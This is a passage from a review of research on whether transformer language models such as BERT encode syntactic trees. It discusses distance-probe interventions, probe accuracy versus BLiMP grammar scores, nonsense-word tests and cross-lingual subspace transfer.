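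They trained distance probes on every layer of BERT-large, some linear and some with hidden layers. Keeping the probe fixed, they then adjusted BERT's vectors for a sentence until the probe's distances closely matched those in one of the two trees. They passed the adjusted vectors through the remaining layers and checked whether BERT's prediction had moved towards the matching verb. They concluded that BERT appears to use a representation of tree distance when it fills in hidden words, but that a version trained further to answer questions does not appear to use one.

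The second result could occur if the model stores the property twice and uses one copy while the probe reads the other. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues tried to avoid this with dropout probes. During training, some of the numbers in each vector are randomly blanked out, so the probe can't depend on a single copy. Without dropout, adjusting BERT's vectors through depth probes had little or no effect on its predictions. With 40 per cent of the numbers blanked out, the effect was much larger, and distance probes also had more influence at higher dropout. Tucker and colleagues also used dropout probes to find evidence that some models trained for other tasks use syntax, and they improved a question-answering model by adding syntactic information to its vectors.

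Damage alone wouldn't push predictions towards the verb that fits the chosen tree, so this is fairly good evidence that BERT uses something related to what distance probes read. It doesn't show that BERT uses the directions found by a rank sweep. The 2022 probes had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and even the linear probes of 2021 did not keep the changes inside their own subspace. For a linear distance probe, the gradient with respect to one word's vector is

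∇ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = 2Bᵀ B(hᵢ − hⱼ)

The gradient is always a combination of the rows of B, so plain gradient descent would change the vectors only in the directions that the probe reads. But Tucker and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each component of the gradient separately and so changes the vectors in other directions too. Repeating the experiment with a 64-row linear probe and plain gradient descent would test more directly whether the model uses the directions that the probe reads.

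*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers and found that only 19 per cent used methods that, like these, intervene on the model.

### Probe accuracy and grammatical judgements

If models use the trees that distance probes recover, we might expect models with higher UUAS to do better on tests of grammar. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes a pair if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

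A UUAS 10 points higher was associated with a BLiMP score only 1.3 points higher, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.117). It was no stronger for the full-width probes, so the rank limit doesn't seem to explain its weakness.

With only 32 models, though, the test can't rule out a moderate relationship. The adjusted R² of 0.049 given earlier corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.57. Comparing models is also an indirect way to test whether a model uses the subspace. Two models could both rely on tree distances but differ on BLiMP because one has seen more text.

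Among the 13 areas of grammar in BLiMP, UUAS significantly predicted performance only on agreement between pronouns such as "themselves" and the nouns they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even this result, because their control probe for GloVe distances, which isn't meant to capture syntax, predicted performance on another grammar task well.

Their comparison of individual sentences is harder to dismiss. For some of the hardest tasks, they checked whether the probe found the link that the grammar depends on, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40 to 60 per cent of sentences. If the two were unrelated and each was right half the time, they would match on 50 per cent. At least for these tasks, whether the probe finds the link is a poor predictor of whether the model will choose the correct sentence.

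### Word meaning and finer grammar

A distance probe may get part of its accuracy from information about particular words. In "I enjoyed your presentations very much", for example, it helps to know that people enjoy presentations. To remove such clues, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced many of the words in their test sentences with invented ones but kept the trees the same. The example above became "I povicated your briticists very much". They trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both the original and the altered test sentences.

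One baseline ignores the words and picks the most typical tree for the sentence's length. For a probe trained with the usual loss, BERT-large's lead over this baseline in distance correlation fell from 0.078 on ordinary sentences to 0.037 on nonsense, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did slightly worse than the left-to-right chain. For probes trained with the perceptron loss, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, but BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of context-free vectors that included word positions. So even without familiar words, the probe still recovers a good deal of what it normally recovers from BERT.

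Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models encode less syntax than people had thought, because the probes may be at fault. The invented words were also new to the language models, whose encoding of the structure may have been less certain. Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) found that a word's surprisal (how unexpected it is in context) hardly affects whether a probe finds its links. They took this as a sign that probes should work fairly well on nonsense. The two results are compatible if the difficulty comes from unfamiliar words rather than from familiar words in unlikely combinations.

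Vigneaux and colleagues found another sign that the probe depends on vocabulary. They measured how often a 64-row probe recovers each of 42 grammatical relations. In all five ordinary models they tested, recovery was worse for relations whose heads vary more in meaning, even with the distance between the words held constant. A purely abstract code for, say, "object of a verb" should work equally well for any verb.

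In a rank sweep, some of the 64 directions may help the probe recognise which words tend to go together. Scoring each probe on both ordinary and nonsense sentences would help show how many. If scores levelled off at rank 32 on nonsense sentences and at rank 64 on ordinary ones, the directions added after rank 32 would mainly help with familiar words.

The subspace also seems to contain grammar that the training trees leave out. Chen and Chin compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In all three trees, one edge links the second subject ("him" or "he") to its verb. Compared with the first question, the probe predicted a longer distance between these two words in the second and a shorter one in the third, in most layers of all 13 models. The differences were between 0.1 and 0.5, compared with a typical distance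 of 2 to 3.

The change from "him eat" to "he ate" could account for part of this. Chen and Chin therefore also replaced the model's internal vectors for the main verb "see" with those for "think", without changing the text. In 8 of the 13 models, this moved the two measured distances in opposite directions, as their theory of clause structure predicts. The experiment shows that earlier processing affects the probe's distances, but Chen and Chin leave open whether the model's behaviour depends on those distances.

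### Short links and rare relations

A plateau in UUAS mostly reflects how well the probe recovers short links, because most links are short. Based on the counts and distances published by Vigneaux and colleagues, about 60 per cent of the links in their newspaper sentences belong to relations that span four words or fewer at least 90 per cent of the time, such as the relation between "the" and its noun. The three relations with the longest spans, all of which join clauses, make up only 2.7 per cent of links. If a higher rank let the probe recover an additional 20 per cent of these long links, UUAS would rise by about 0.5 points, and the curve would still look flat on a typical graph.

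Probes find links less often when the words are far apart or deep in the tree. In the regression by Vigneaux and colleagues, recovery of a relation falls by about 17 points each time its typical distance doubles. In the 2025 study by Diego-Simón and colleagues, trained probes did only about as well as the raw vectors for words ten edges from the root.

Distance hardly mattered in the model trained on shuffled sentences, so the trees and the score alone don't explain why longer links are harder (though that model recovered too few links to show much of an effect). The relations also ranked differently in that model. Fixed phrases such as "up to" were among the easiest for BERT and among the hardest for the shuffled model, so BERT probably succeeds with them because it has learned common word sequences. A probe can get such links right without any general representation of syntax.

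The random-projection calculation gives a reason to expect that links between clauses need a higher rank. With the blurred code, a two-edge path makes the probe miss a given link 2 per cent of the time at rank k = 64 and 0.2 per cent at k = 128. The word "the" normally links only to its noun, so that link competes only with the noun's other links. If there are two, the chance of an error is at most 4 per cent at k = 64 and 0.4 per cent at k = 128. A link between two verbs, each with four other links, has eight competitors, so the limits are 16 and 1.6 per cent. Doubling the rank could therefore improve recovery by up to 14 percentage points for the link between verbs and by less than 4 for "the".

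Whether this happens in real models is unknown, because neither Vigneaux and colleagues nor Diego-Simón and colleagues varied the rank in these experiments. A sweep with a separate curve for each relation would show whether it does, though rare relations would need more test sentences. The development set used by Vigneaux and colleagues has only 56 examples of parataxis, in which two clauses are loosely placed side by side, so one link changes the score for that relation by 1.8 points.

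### Shared directions across languages

The best evidence that distance probes find a real syntactic subspace comes from comparing languages. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) fitted probes to a single model trained on text in 104 languages and tested 11 of those languages, including Arabic, Chinese, English and Finnish. In the languages whose rank sweeps they plotted, UUAS again stopped improving at about rank 64 or 128.

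They then trained a probe on ten of the languages and tested it on the eleventh. These are the average scores:

| Probe | UUAS | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 47.9 | 0.554 |
| Model with untrained layers | 52.9 | 0.649 |
| Trained on the other ten languages | 70.4 | 0.786 |
| Trained on all eleven languages | 74.1 | 0.804 |
| Trained on the test language | 76.8 | 0.824 |

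A probe trained only on the other languages achieves about 70 per cent of the UUAS gain of a probe trained on the test language, with gains measured over the better baseline for each language. A plateau doesn't imply this transfer. If the model used separate directions for each language, every curve could still flatten at rank 64, but a probe trained on the other languages would fail.

But transfer alone doesn't rule out the spread-out code. In the imaginary model where every sentence uses different directions, a random projection recovers trees equally well in all languages. This code can't easily explain how the subspaces relate to each other, though. Chi and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces for different languages, and ranked the languages by how close their subspaces were and by how well their probes transferred. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.78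 for UUAS and 0.82 for distance correlation. If many sets of 64 directions worked equally well, training would pick one more or less arbitrarily, and we would have little reason to expect the angles to predict transfer.

Shared word order isn't the whole explanation either. In French, some adjectives come before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages where adjectives nearly always come first found 86 per cent of the French adjective-noun links when the adjective came after the noun and 84 per cent when it came before.

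The probes also revealed some structure that they weren't trained to find. Chi and colleagues plotted the differences between the transformed vectors of linked words in two dimensions. These differences formed clusters that largely matched grammatical relations such as subject and object, across languages, though the training trees had no labels. But many of the same clusters appeared when the researchers replaced the probe with the 32 directions along which the differences varied most, so this information is not confined to the directions that the probe selects.

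Some of the overlap between languages may have nothing to do with syntax. Related languages share pieces of words, and Chi and colleagues couldn't fully separate this effect from that of shared grammar. Probes for any target may also favour the directions in which the vectors vary most, and these could be similar in every language. One could check this by training probes for word position and word meaning in each language and measuring how close their subspaces are across languages. If syntactic subspaces were no closer than these, the overlap would reflect the model's general geometry more than a shared code for syntax.
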